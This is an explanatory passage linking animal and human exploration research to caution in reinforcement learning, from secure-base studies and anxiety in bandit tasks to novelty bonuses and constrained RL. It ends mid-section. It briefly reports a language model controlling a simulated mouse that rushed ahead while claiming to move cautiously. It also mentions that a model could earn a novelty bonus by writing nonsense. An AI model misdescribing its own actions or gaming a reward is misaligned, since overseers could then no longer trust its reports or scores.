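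Horn and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to the owner. Their evidence for this is incomplete, because the difference between the silent owner and the silent stranger was not significant either (*p* = 0.088). The stranger may have helped a little. However, *Secure base effect in former shelter dogs and other family dogs*, a 2021 follow-up, found no evidence in two experiments that strangers gave dogs security. In one of them, dogs did no better with a stranger than alone. The owner's presence helped dogs whether or not they had once lived in a shelter.

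These experiments measured persistence with a food toy, which is not quite the same as willingness to approach something new. Dogs that would not take food in their owner's absence were excluded beforehand, so the experiments may underestimate the effect in dogs generally. The dogs also spent more time beside the experimenter when their owners were away, so they may have worked less partly because they were looking for company.

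### A rat's home base

A place can also serve as a base. A rat in an unfamiliar arena usually chooses one or two places where it grooms itself and spends most of its time, and it makes trips from there. *Security, Information, and Memory Determine Locomotor Exploration in Rattus Norvegicus* describes the outward part of a trip as slow and winding, with frequent short stops. The rat then runs straight back without stopping. In a lit arena, rats tend to settle beside a landmark such as a box, a cone or a corner. After enough training, they may keep using the same place even when experimenters remove the landmark.

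Rats also explore from a home base when they can move in three dimensions. In *Volumetric spatial behaviour in rats reveals the anisotropic organisation of navigation*, rats in a climbing frame often made vertical trips that started and ended at a home base near the bottom.

The quick return could mean that the rat is nervous, or that it knows the way back. But as rats become familiar with a route, they start to go out faster than they return. Knowledge of the way cannot easily explain this change, since the rat should by then know the way home better than ever. If the rat first hurried home because it was nervous, it makes sense that it stops hurrying as the route becomes familiar. The home base may offer little protection, though, since a rat beside a cone in an open arena is hardly safer than a rat a metre away.

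### Learning that a cue means safety

A caregiver or a familiar corner could reassure an animal because the animal has learned to associate it with the absence of harm. Psychologists call such a cue a safety signal. To create one, an experimenter might give a rat a mild shock after a light, but never when a tone accompanies the light. The light leads the rat to expect a shock, and when none comes, the rat learns that the tone means no shock is coming.

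The prediction errors introduced earlier can describe this learning. Suppose the light's threat value is 1, and continued pairings with shock keep it there. The tone starts at 0. After each trial with both,

new value of tone = old value + 0.2 × (actual harm − predicted harm),

where the predicted harm is the sum of the two values. No shock comes on the first trial, so the error is −1 and the tone's value falls to −0.20. It reaches −0.36 after two trials and −0.67 after five.

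Unlike a safety signal, the mere absence of a threat cue leaves the predicted harm unchanged. If a separately trained buzzer has a threat value of 0.8, switching off the light does not make the buzzer less frightening, but playing the tone after its five trials reduces the total threat value to 0.13. Experimenters combine cues this way to test whether a cue signals safety or is merely neutral. They also check whether the animal is slow to learn to fear the cue when shocks start to follow it, as it should be if the cue has a negative value.

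In this model, a tone that the rat hears only in a peaceful cage keeps a value of 0, because the rat expects no harm and so has no error to learn from. Similarly, a rat need not fear a food that has never made it ill, but eating that food would not make a strange noise less alarming. A mother could become a true safety signal if her child often expects something unpleasant and it does not happen when she is there.

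Most research on how the brain processes safety signals has been done in rodents. In mice, learning that a tone means safety weakens the amygdala's response to it and strengthens the response in part of the striatum. This suggests that safety involves more than switching off fear. In rats, the insula, a region of the cortex, seems to be needed for a safety signal to reduce the after-effects of uncontrollable shock. It is uncertain how far the effect of a caregiver's presence depends on the same circuits.

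### When the companion cannot help

If learned safety is the explanation, company helps an animal explore by lowering its estimate of danger. Company might instead improve the animal's chance of escape or reduce its stress response (social buffering).

Suppose an infant monkey alone in a strange place estimates a 10% chance that a predator will find it and a 30% chance that it will die if found, for an overall risk of 3%. If its mother's presence makes a predator seem half as likely to find it, the risk falls to 1.5%. The risk is also 1.5% if she instead halves its chance of dying once found, because she can snatch it up. If her presence instead damps its stress response, the infant may still expect a 3% risk but be less disturbed by it. The infant could explore the same amount in all three cases, just as pessimism and risk aversion could make a mouse equally timid.

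A companion that is present but cannot help makes the explanations easier to separate.

| Explanation | Prediction with a helpless companion |
|---|---|
| Lower estimate of danger | The animal explores more, unless it has come to harm in the companion's presence |
| Better chance of escape | The animal explores no more than when alone, provided it knows that the companion is helpless |
| Damped stress response | The animal explores more and has a weaker hormonal stress response, even if it expects as much danger as before |

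Harlow's artificial mothers could not defend a monkey, and the silent owners in opaque glasses gave their dogs no help. Both still encouraged activity, which suggests that a better chance of escape is not the only explanation. The evidence would be stronger if the animals had known that no help was available. An infant monkey may treat anything it can cling to as a refuge, and a dog may expect its owner to get up if something goes wrong.

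A lower estimate of danger is harder to separate from a damped stress response. Horn and colleagues scored each dog's distress during separation in an earlier test and found that it wasn't clearly related to how little the dog worked when its owner was away (a correlation of −0.14). If distress explained the effect, the most distressed dogs should have worked least. But with only 20 dogs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.32. The researchers also measured behaviour rather than stress hormones, and a dog can be stressed without showing it.

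Company does not always make animals bolder. Some birds hesitate longer at new objects when others are present, perhaps because each can wait for another to take the risk, as some guppies do when they leave predator inspection to a companion. A companion may also compete with an animal or distract it. In Horn and colleagues' second experiment, the dogs spent considerable time close to their silent owners, often touching them. The researchers suggest that the owners' unnatural lack of response may have bothered the dogs.

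### Reading attachment from exploration

Many psychologists use the Strange Situation to classify the relationship between infant and caregiver. Critics object that the result may depend on the infant's temperament. A timid baby might explore little and cry a lot however well its parents treat it.

Defenders can reply that the classification depends mainly on how the infant behaves when the mother returns, not on how much it explores or cries. Group A infants avoid or ignore her, while group B infants seek contact or interaction. Group C infants may seek contact but angrily resist it, or may be too passive to seek it. Ainsworth (1979) describes group B infants as using their mothers as a secure base before the separations. But one subgroup of B explores little from the start, and group A infants tend to explore more enthusiastically than some in group C. The amount of exploration is therefore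 a poor guide to attachment by itself.

This reply only partly succeeds, because temperament could also affect how a baby greets its mother. A better test is to observe the same infant separately with each parent. Studies that do this generally find only weak agreement between the two classifications, so temperament is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Ainsworth also compared the classifications with how 23 of the 56 infants had behaved at home, where her team had visited them since birth. But she and her colleagues had changed their system after reviewing how these mothers and infants interacted, and had divided the infants into eight subgroups. A match with behaviour at home in the same small sample is therefore weaker evidence than a match in a new one. In 1954, Glen Heathers studied how upset 31 two-year-olds became when a stranger drove them to nursery school. Children with warmer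 mothers tended to be less upset, but the correlations were generally low.

The other objection is cultural. Three minutes with a stranger may be routine for an infant who goes to day care but extremely alarming for one who has rarely been apart from its mother. Critics have made this point about Japan in particular. If the separations frighten one group of infants much more than another, differences in exploration or clinging may reflect what the infants are used to rather than how secure they are with their mothers.

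In Ainsworth's defense, she saw infants use their mothers as a secure base in Uganda years before she tested any in Baltimore. Her procedure also allowed experimenters to cut a separation short if the stranger could not comfort a distressed infant. The observations in Uganda are good evidence that exploring from a caregiver is not unique to American families, but they do not show that the eight episodes of her test are equally stressful everywhere. Ainsworth later regretted that researchers so often used the test without observing the families at home.

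## How anxiety and intolerance of uncertainty change human exploration

A child who feels unsafe usually explores less, but an anxious adult may explore less or more. Someone who hates not knowing what a letter from the hospital says may leave it unopened for a week to put off any bad news, or open it immediately to end the uncertainty.

Psychologists distinguish state anxiety, how anxious a person is at the moment, from trait anxiety, how anxious she tends to be in general. A state questionnaire might ask how tense she feels right now, and a trait questionnaire how often she worries about things that don't matter. Intolerance of uncertainty is a tendency to be distressed by not knowing what will happen. Some questionnaire items about it ask whether she always wants to know what is coming, and others ask whether she is unable to act when she is unsure. *Effects of emotion on prospection during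 decision-making*, a review, reports that people who worry more are also more intolerant of uncertainty, even after allowing for anxiety and depression.

The review also reports that anxious people stop sooner in the balloon-pumping task. But a player who stops early may just want to keep the money her pumps have earned, so the task is a poor test of whether she wants information.

### Directed and random exploration

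Most researchers measure exploration with simulated slot machines, whose payouts a player can discover only by playing. In directed exploration, she chooses a machine because she is uncertain about its payouts. In random exploration, her choices vary more when she is more uncertain overall, so she sometimes tries the worse-looking machine by chance.

Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, used a formula that separates the two:

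chance of choosing the left machine = Φ(*aV* + *bR* + *cV*/*T*).

*V* is how many more points the player expects from the left machine than from the right, and *R* is how much more uncertain she is about the left machine than the right. *T* is her total uncertainty, the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties. The function Φ turns a score into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. The researchers estimate the weights *a*, *b* and *c* from many choices.

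In this invented example, the first player uses only value (*a* = 0.5), the second adds a bonus for uncertainty (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2), and the third explores randomly (*c* = 1). The percentages are each player's chance of choosing the left machine.

| Extra points expected from left | Uncertainty, left and right | Value only | Directed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 50% | 66% | 50% |
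| 1 | 1 and 1 | 69% | 69% | 76% |
| 1 | 3 and 3 | 69% | 69% | 59% |

Only the directed explorer prefers the uncertain machine when both seem equally good, while only the random explorer chooses less consistently when both machines become more uncertain. A player with a low *a* also chooses inconsistently, but how inconsistently does not depend on uncertainty. Fan and colleagues call this undirected exploration.

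### Less exploration or more

Fan and colleagues tested 501 people online and then another 484. Each machine was labeled "stable" or "fluctuating", and the average payout of a fluctuating machine drifted over time. The researchers separated somatic anxiety (physical symptoms such as sweating and trembling) from cognitive anxiety (worry and intrusive thoughts).

On average, people favoured the more uncertain machine, with a *b* of 0.137 in the first experiment and 0.209 in the second. For each standard deviation of somatic anxiety, *b* was lower by 0.070 and 0.050, which is about half of the first average and a quarter of the second. Cognitive anxiety had no detectable relationship with any kind of exploration. The *p*-values for somatic anxiety were 0.034 and 0.032, and the researchers tested 12 combinations of trait and strategy in each experiment without correcting for multiple comparisons.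 The replication is therefore more convincing than either result alone. The researchers found stronger evidence that people with more somatic anxiety more consistently chose the machine that seemed better.

In the second experiment, players also predicted payouts and rated their confidence. Those with more somatic anxiety reported smaller differences in confidence between the machines, so they may have explored less because they noticed less of the uncertainty, rather than because they were afraid of the uncertain machine.

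Two other results agree with this. In a sample of 416 people, *Lower levels of directed exploration and reflective thinking* reports less directed exploration among those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Researchers who measured intolerance of uncertainty found that less tolerant people explored less, both randomly and in a directed way.

In *A neural and behavioral trade-off between value and uncertainty underlies exploratory decisions*, Aberg, Toren and Paz (2021) found the opposite. Their 28 participants chose among three machines whose payouts rose and fell at different speeds. The researchers counted a choice as exploratory if the player switched to a machine without the highest estimated value. More anxious people explored more, with a correlation of 0.71 when trying to avoid losing points and 0.57 when trying to win them. They gave less weight to expected value and more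 to how long they had left a machine untried. Players who explored a moderate amount did best, since those who explored too little missed changes in the payouts and those who explored too much gave up good payouts.

*Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* supports this more weakly, in a much larger sample of 580 people. Those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression chose a new option more often, but the correlation was only 0.19.

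Witte, Wise and colleagues (2024) suspected that worry drives the extra exploration. Their preprint, *Exploring the Unexplored*, describes a task in which neighbouring options had similar rewards and exploring too much was risky. People who worried more had a stronger preference for new options, and their choices were not just more random. In a second study, the researchers used an exercise based on psychotherapy to reduce worry, and concluded that worry may cause the extra exploration. This experiment is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because people who worry more also differ in many other ways.

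Lloyd, Roiser and colleagues predicted that anxious people would explore more, but the studies of anxiety in their review, *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* (2024), gave mixed results. The 29 studies in the review used tasks and participants that were too different to combine into one estimate.

### Physical symptoms and worry

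The studies' results may differ because the studies measured different kinds of anxiety. Fan and colleagues point out that the questionnaire Aberg and colleagues used mainly reflects negative mood. In the first experiment by Fan and colleagues, people with more negative mood did show more directed exploration, but their second experiment did not confirm this.

Experiments that change anxiety fit this explanation quite well. People with anxiety or depression sought more information than healthy people while breathing normally. When the experimenters made breathing harder, which brings on physical anxiety, the same people sought less information. Physical anxiety may therefore reduce exploration while worry increases it.

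Worriers also seem unusually alert to possible harm, which would give them a reason to check unfamiliar options. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes a task in which people with more chronic worry found it harder to ignore information about punishment, even on trials where no punishment was possible. In *Latent subdimensions of anxiety and depression differentially influence exertion of effort*, worriers were more willing to make an effort to avoid a threat.

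But if worry increases exploration, Fan and colleagues should have found an effect of cognitive anxiety, and they found none. Their task may have given worriers little to check. A player with two machines and ten choices can try both machines in the first two choices, and after that neither is new. Worriers may be more attracted to an untried option than to one whose payout has become less certain.

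### Gains, losses and the use of information

Aberg and colleagues found that anxiety had much the same relationship with exploration for gains and losses. Their results therefore give little support to the idea that anxious people explore more when they could lose something.

*Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* (Krueger, Wilson and Cohen, 2017) compared exploration for gains and losses but did not measure anxiety. It used the horizon task, which tests whether people explore in order to use the information later. Players choose between two machines. They make the first four choices as instructed, and in some games these show them one machine's payout once and the other's three times. They then have either one free choice or six. With only one, they have no chance to use what they learn from it. The task measures directed exploration by how much more likely players are to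 choose the less-known machine when they have six free choices than when they have one.

Krueger and colleagues analysed 34 people and found that they used directed and random exploration equally for gains and losses. However, when people could lose points, they chose the less-known machine more often, even with only one choice left to make. The researchers think people expected losses to be milder than the first result suggested, and that this optimism mattered most for the machine they had seen only once.

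The horizon task shows how a person can both dislike uncertainty and want information. Suppose a calm person chooses the less-known machine 50% of the time with one choice left and 58% with six, while an anxious person chooses it 38% and 50% of the time. The anxious person chooses it less often in both cases, but her rate rises more when the information is useful (12 percentage points instead of 8). Researchers could therefore report that she explores less or more, depending on whether they compare the rates or the increases.

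*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* found that people generally chose to learn about lesser-known options but turned to better-known ones when overall uncertainty was highest, so avoiding uncertainty isn't necessarily a sign of anxiety.

### When looking is dangerous

An anxious person may check an uncertain option when a bad choice would lose only a few points, as at a slot machine, but stay away when checking is dangerous. Bach, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2014), in *Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, made approach riskier in a computer game modelled on rodent tests such as the open field. Players collected tokens worth money while a virtual predator slept in one corner, and the opposite corner was safe. The predator could wake at any time, and if it caught them, they lost everything they had collected in that round.

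In three experiments with 24, 25 and 19 people, players stayed further from the predator and spent more time in the safe corner when the predator was more dangerous. These differences grew during a round, as players had more tokens to lose. Seven patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, were less cautious than 12 healthy people. When the predator woke, it caught the patients 96% of the time and the healthy people 72%. The patients seemed to know how dangerous the predators were, so ignorance does not easily explain their behaviour. However, their epilepsy drugs might have made them less anxious.

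The game also resembles the rodent tests in how drugs and brain damage affect behaviour. Benzodiazepines affect behaviour in a human test of this kind, and amygdala damage reduces anxiety-like behaviour in it, according to the title of a 2017 paper by Korn and colleagues listed by the Max Planck UCL Centre's *Threat Avoidance Group*. This is good evidence that the tests engage systems that control caution. But Bach and colleagues compared levels of threat, not anxious and calm people, so their results do not show that anxious people explore less when exploring is dangerous. The worriers in *Exploring the Unexplored* still preferred new options when exploration was risky, though they risked only a poor result in a game.

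### How reliable the tasks are

Some of the disagreement may be noise. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave 236 people three slot-machine tasks and retested 175 of them six weeks later. For directed exploration, agreement between sessions (where 1 is perfect) was about 0.51 in two of the tasks and 0.30 in the horizon task. Directed exploration scores from different tasks correlated at only 0.12 to 0.39.

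Unreliable scores make correlations look weaker than they are. If the true correlation between anxiety and directed exploration were 0.20, a task with a reliability of 0.51 would lower the observed correlation to about 0.14, even if the anxiety questionnaire were perfectly reliable. Detecting it with 80% probability would then take roughly 380 people. With 28 people, only a correlation above about 0.37 is statistically significant, so the significant correlations found in small studies tend to be too large. The correlation of 0.71 reported by Aberg and colleagues is probably too high, even though a pilot study of 20 people also found that anxious people explored more.

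The 2025 study found no significant relationship between exploration and a combined measure of anxiety and depression. That measure included both physical symptoms and worry, whose opposite effects could have cancelled out. The study also found that people with better working memory made more use of both value and uncertainty in their choices and reported less anxiety and depression. Differences in working memory could therefore explain the other correlations between anxiety and exploration, even if neither affects the other.

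### Avoidance and exposure therapy

Even if anxious people explore normally at slot machines, avoiding what they fear can keep them afraid. Suppose a woman who was once trapped in a lift believes she has a 20% chance of being trapped on any ride, but holds this belief as weakly as if it were based on only five rides. After 20 uneventful rides, her estimate would fall to 4%. If she always takes the stairs, it stays at 20%, much as timid mice that avoid a toy never learn that it is safe.

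Fan and colleagues add that avoidance can strengthen itself when the world changes. The longer someone avoids an option, the more outdated her last experience of it becomes, and the added uncertainty gives her more reason to stay away.

Exposure therapy breaks this cycle. The patient approaches what she fears in planned steps and stays long enough to find out whether the harm she expects occurs. Therapists often ask her to give up precautions too, because she may credit them for her safety. Suppose that, in the model of safety signals described earlier, a lift has a threat value of 1 and carrying a phone has a value of −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.2, a safe ride without the phone lowers the lift's threat to 0.80. With the phone she expects less harm, so the same ride lowers the lift's threat only to 0.92.

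Randomised trials show that exposure therapy reduces fear in phobias, panic disorder and several other conditions. Because these trials assign treatment at random, they are much better evidence of cause than a correlation between anxiety and exploration. They suggest that avoidance helps maintain fear, but not that it originally caused the fear. Patients may also improve because they get used to the sensations of fear or gain confidence in coping with them. Fear often returns later or in a different place, so the treatment seems to add an expectation of safety without erasing the old expectation of harm.

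One form of exposure therapy could test the explanation based on physical symptoms. In this therapy, patients with panic disorder deliberately bring on the sensations they fear, for example by breathing through a straw or spinning in a chair, until a racing heart or dizziness no longer alarms them. If physical anxiety suppresses directed exploration, these patients should choose uncertain slot machines more often after treatment than similar patients still waiting for it. If the treatment only corrects their beliefs about a racing heart, their fear should decrease but their choices should stay the same.

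## How reinforcement learning rewards exploration without caution

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi et al., 2021) points out that a program that learns by trial and error collects its own data. If it visits only part of its environment, it learns only about that part and may make poor decisions, just as someone who always takes the stairs never finds out that the lift is safe. Researchers therefore give the program a reason to explore.

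The simplest way to explore is for the program to choose the best option found so far most of the time and a random one now and then. Amin and colleagues warn that this can slow learning, and that a program choosing at random may repeatedly take the same unsafe action. Many researchers prefer directed exploration, which is more efficient, but its best-known methods give the program no reason to be wary of the unknown.

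### Optimism under uncertainty

Optimism under uncertainty means valuing each option as highly as the evidence so far allows, then choosing the one with the highest value. The program either discovers a useful option or lowers its estimate of a bad one and moves on.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned this principle into a simple rule for choosing among slot machines whose payouts lie between 0 and 1. The program plays the machine with the highest

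score = average payout + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of plays so far, *n* is the number of plays on that machine and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term shrinks as the program plays the machine. It grows slowly while the program plays the others, so the program never gives up on any machine for good.

Suppose that after 104 plays, a program has tried one machine 100 times and another only four times.

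| | Well-known machine | Little-known machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Number of plays | 100 | 4 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.30 | 1.52 |
| Average plus uncertainty | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| Average minus uncertainty | 0.30 | −1.22 |

The program chooses the little-known machine, although its average payout is half that of the other. No machine can pay 1.82, but four plays provide almost no evidence against a high average. If the average stays at 0.30, the program plays this machine 22 more times before going back to the well-known one.

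The program loses little from these extra plays in the long run. Auer and colleagues proved that its total loss from playing inferior machines grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. If the true averages are 0.6 and 0.3, their proof implies that the program plays the worse machine at most about 1,230 times, on average, in its first million plays.

Subtracting the uncertainty term reverses the choice. The familiar machine then scores 0.30 and the other −1.22, so the program chooses the familiar one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) adds the term for programs that learn by acting and subtracts it for programs that learn from a fixed set of records. A program of the second kind cannot try an option to check an optimistic estimate, so there is less reason for it to use one. The mice that start with a default threat value for a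 new toy behave more as if they were subtracting the term.

### Novelty as a reward

A program with many possible states can receive extra reward for visiting unfamiliar ones. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, describe the usual form,

total reward = ordinary reward + α × bonus,

where α sets the strength of the bonus. In a count-based method, the bonus is 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the program has met the state. It is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. If states rarely repeat, researchers can use a prediction-error bonus instead, which is larger when a neural network is worse at predicting something about the state.

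The novelty bonus depends on how unfamiliar a state is, not on how dangerous it might be. A meadow and a cliff edge earn the same bonus if they are equally unfamiliar. In Berlyne's terms, the program has a reward system for novelty but no aversion system, so no state is too strange to earn the bonus. The program can learn from ordinary rewards to avoid the cliff, but only after something bad has happened there.

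Henaff and colleagues tested bonuses in a simulated maze with walls of lava. The agent received a reward only for reaching the exit, and touching the lava ended the attempt. Without a bonus, agents scored close to zero. With a bonus based on all their past experience, agents averaged 0.99 when every attempt used the same map. This bonus failed completely when each attempt used a new map, but agents with a bonus that counted only visits during the current attempt averaged 0.87.

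These agents could touch the lava thousands of times during training and start again each time. A real animal would have had one attempt.

### When a mistake is permanent

Optimism is efficient if the agent can recover from a bad choice and use what it has learned. Much of the theory guarantees this by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) argues that such an environment poses no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake.

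Suppose instead that an agent explores 100 unknown states, each with an independent 1% chance of being a trap with no way out. Its chance of surviving all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The upper-confidence rule does not reduce this risk, because it begins by trying every option once, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes. If the options were 100 unfamiliar foods, each with a 1% chance of being lethal, about 63% of animals following the rule would die before they could compare any scores. As with the rat's unfamiliar grain, exploring may be worthwhile if the possible harm is temporary but not if it is permanent.

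### Curiosity and the asymptotically optimal agent

Cohen and colleagues proved a more general result about agents that are guaranteed to become "asymptotically optimal". Such an agent eventually does as well as possible from its current position in any environment a computer could simulate, including one with random events. This standard is low in one respect, since an agent in a trap meets it by making the best of the trap. But it is still very demanding, because the agent cannot rule out any of these environments in advance.

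The theorem also requires that the environment never restarts and contains no "heaven", meaning a course of action that brings the agent ever closer to permanently receiving the maximum reward. Under these conditions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or reach a point after which it no longer keeps getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent that can act freely in the real world can usually find a way to destroy itself.

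An agent that often finds itself at the top of a cliff might stop jumping after four jumps. Its experience so far would be consistent with a world in which a fifth jump brings the maximum reward forever. In that world, the agent never becomes optimal if it never jumps again. The guarantee that it will become optimal covers that world too, so it has to jump a fifth time. The same argument applies to every later jump and to anything else the agent might try. If each jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 jumps and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

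This proof covers agents whose performance converges to the optimum. For agents that become optimal only on average over time, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, that the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

The theorem does not imply that every curious agent will meet with disaster, and it does not predict when disaster would happen. Practical programs do not come with such a broad guarantee. Upper-confidence rules, for example, have no obvious extension to environments this general. But Cohen and colleagues note that programs designed to keep their total loss low in ergodic environments are known to fall into traps in environments that have them.

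An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up the guarantee. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

An agent that weighs its beliefs by probability may also stop exploring, even when there is no danger. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.50 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it again on turn 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%, and a further try is worth at most 0.46. The agent should then stop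 trying it for good, even though it may be giving up twice its current reward.

### Eight mice, a robot and a simulated mouse

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice with a reinforcement learning agent. Eight thirsty laboratory mice crossed a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them. If the robot came within 27.5 cm, it blew a puff of air at the mouse. The researchers then trained the agent in a simulated copy of the arena, where it received +1 for reaching the goal uncaught, −1 for being puffed, and no bonus for novelty. The agent learned a model of the arena and used it to plan a few steps ahead.

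| | Mice | Simulated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 86% | about 80% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Paths that mostly followed walls | about 70% | 0% |
| Trials with a wait near the start | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average trial, in quarter-second steps | 14.0 | 7.1 |

The mice and the agent succeeded about equally often, but the mice paused at the entrance and behind obstacles, while the agent headed straight for the goal even when it could not see the predator. Mice began to avoid the robot after a single puff, whereas the agent typically needed several. With enough training, two other learning methods produced equally reckless agents.

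Han and colleagues also let ChatGPT control the simulated mouse. It too moved straight in, while describing itself as "moving cautiously". This is weak evidence about language models because the researchers ran only a few trials, due to the cost, and the model is now old. Their instructions also included a sample answer in which the mouse moved towards the goal and claimed to be keeping its distance from the predator, so the model may have copied both the movement and the cautious words.

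Two changes made the trained agent more like a mouse. For the first, Han and colleagues changed its memory by filling half of each training batch with bad experiences and amplifying these by a factor of 200. The agent then took more varied routes and followed walls more, but still did not wait at the entrance.

The second change penalized places where the choice of action matters a lot. Suppose the agent has three actions in each of two places. In the first they are worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and in the second, close to the predator, 0.6, −1 and −2. The best action is worth 0.6 in both places, but the variance of the three values is about 0.007 in the first and 1.15 in the second. Subtracting 0.2 times the variance leaves the first place at 0.60 and lowers the second to 0.37. With both changes, the agent waited in 32.4% of trials and took about 14 steps on average.

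When Han and colleagues penalised every surprising event, the agent still did not wait. They suspect the penalty also discouraged useful changes, such as moving from a dangerous place to a safe one.

The overlap between the places the agent visited and those the mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1% with the two successful changes. This measure doesn't account for how often they visited each place. Han and colleagues also combined the paths of two modified agents, trained with different penalties, which could have increased the overlap. They describe the method as a proof of concept, because training was unstable and caution appeared only with particular settings.

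### Did the agent lack self-preservation?

Han and colleagues' reinforcement learning agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point if it was captured. The researchers chose equal values because water and a puff of air are both fairly mild for a mouse. They conclude that reinforcement learning agents lack an instinct for self-preservation and readily risk "death" to save a little time, but the agent had no life to preserve and risked only the loss of a point.

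The agent may therefore have been right to take these risks, given its reward. Rewards lost 0.5% of their value with each step, so taking 14 steps instead of 7 reduced the value of reaching the goal from about 0.97 to 0.93. If all the agent's failures were captures and a capture ended the trial, waiting would have been worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of capture from 20% to below about 18.9%.

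That improvement is small, however. If waiting could have given the agent the mice's success rate, it would have earned about 0.67 points per trial instead of 0.58. So either waiting offered almost no protection in the simulation, or the agent had not found the best strategy. Scoring the fast and cautious agents by the original rewards would help show which is true.

These rewards also don't represent death. If the penalty for capture were 1,000 points, even an agent that was caught as rarely as the mice would lose about 140 points per trial, and its best strategy would be never to leave the entrance. Amplifying the agent's memories of bad experiences made it more careful, which also suggests that the size of the penalty matters. The agent may have been reckless mainly because those experiences originally counted for so little.

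The mice had also inherited a tendency to stay near walls and probably a fear of large things that chase them, so one puff was enough to confirm what they already expected. The agent had to learn from its own captures that the predator mattered. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the mice had this advantage.

The agent and the mice also visited different amounts of the arena, but the researchers recorded the agent's paths after training, when it had already explored and settled on a route. The 21.3% of the arena it visited therefore reflects how it used what it had learned, not how curious it was early in training. The experiment shows that an agent trained on mild penalties can behave much less cautiously than a mouse, but it does not test whether novelty bonuses make agents reckless.

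### Novelty bonuses in current use

Researchers still use these bonuses because agents without them can stop exploring too soon. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, so it had to make mistakes and remember them. When each wrong step also carried a penalty of 1/128 of the reward for success, all six kinds of agent they tested stopped succeeding altogether, although the best strategy had not changed. Adding either of two novelty bonuses raised the success rates of the five kinds with memory to between 13% and 59%.

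Like timid mice, the agents without an exploration bonus avoided a small penalty and so never learned how to succeed. The bonus was useful here because mistakes did no lasting harm.

Novelty bonuses can do more lasting damage to language models. In one common training method, a model attempts problems, such as mathematical ones, and a program rewards correct answers. A bonus for unusual answers might help the model discover new ways to solve the problems. But Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that adding such a bonus directly to the reward made a model worse at tests of general knowledge. Training on mathematics doesn't reward the model for recovering what it has lost elsewhere, so the damage is hard to repair.

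Punjwani and Goldblum instead train a separate copy of the model to explore. The copy earns the novelty bonus only when its answer is correct, because otherwise it could increase its reward by writing original nonsense. They then use the copy's good solutions to teach a second model, which never receives the bonus. With the same training budget, this gave better average results in mathematics than the standard method for all three small models they tested, and it avoided the loss of general knowledge. The exploring copy may still deteriorate, but nobody has to use it afterwards. Similarly, a rat that smells food on a healthy companion's breath benefits from a risk that another animal has already taken.

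## Ways to build caution into reinforcement learning

A programmer can make a learning program more cautious by changing its goal so that bad outcomes count for more, limiting the harm it may do, making it assume the worst when it lacks information, or letting it ask for help. These methods differ in what the programmer has to know beforehand, and some allow a lot of harm while the program is learning.

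### A limit on harm

Han and colleagues' simulated mouse lost only one point when the predator caught it, which may be why it was reckless. In a constrained decision process, the programmer does not have to put a price on harm. The program counts rewards and costs separately, and tries to

maximise expected reward, while keeping expected cost at or below a limit *d*.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that earns more reward the closer it gets to its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. If the cost limit *d* is 0.1 per trip, the robot is allowed an average of one collision in ten trips.

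A limit on the average still permits serious harm. This robot could have ten collisions on one trip in a hundred and none on the others. If the cost of 1 stood for the robot's destruction, even a limit of 0.01 would allow a 1% chance of destruction on every trip.

Many methods also apply the limit only to the program's policy, or way of behaving, at the end of training. If a robot starts with two collisions per trip and improves steadily to 0.1 over 1,000 training trips, it has about 1,050 collisions before it meets the limit. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from 2019, became a common test for this kind of learning. Constrained policy optimisation, a method from 2017, became a standard point of comparison, but As and colleagues list it among the methods that do not ensure safety during learning.

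Another approach is to add a safety filter, which checks each action and changes it if it looks dangerous. A filter works with almost any learning program, but it can keep the program away from places where it would learn something useful.

### Expanding a safe set

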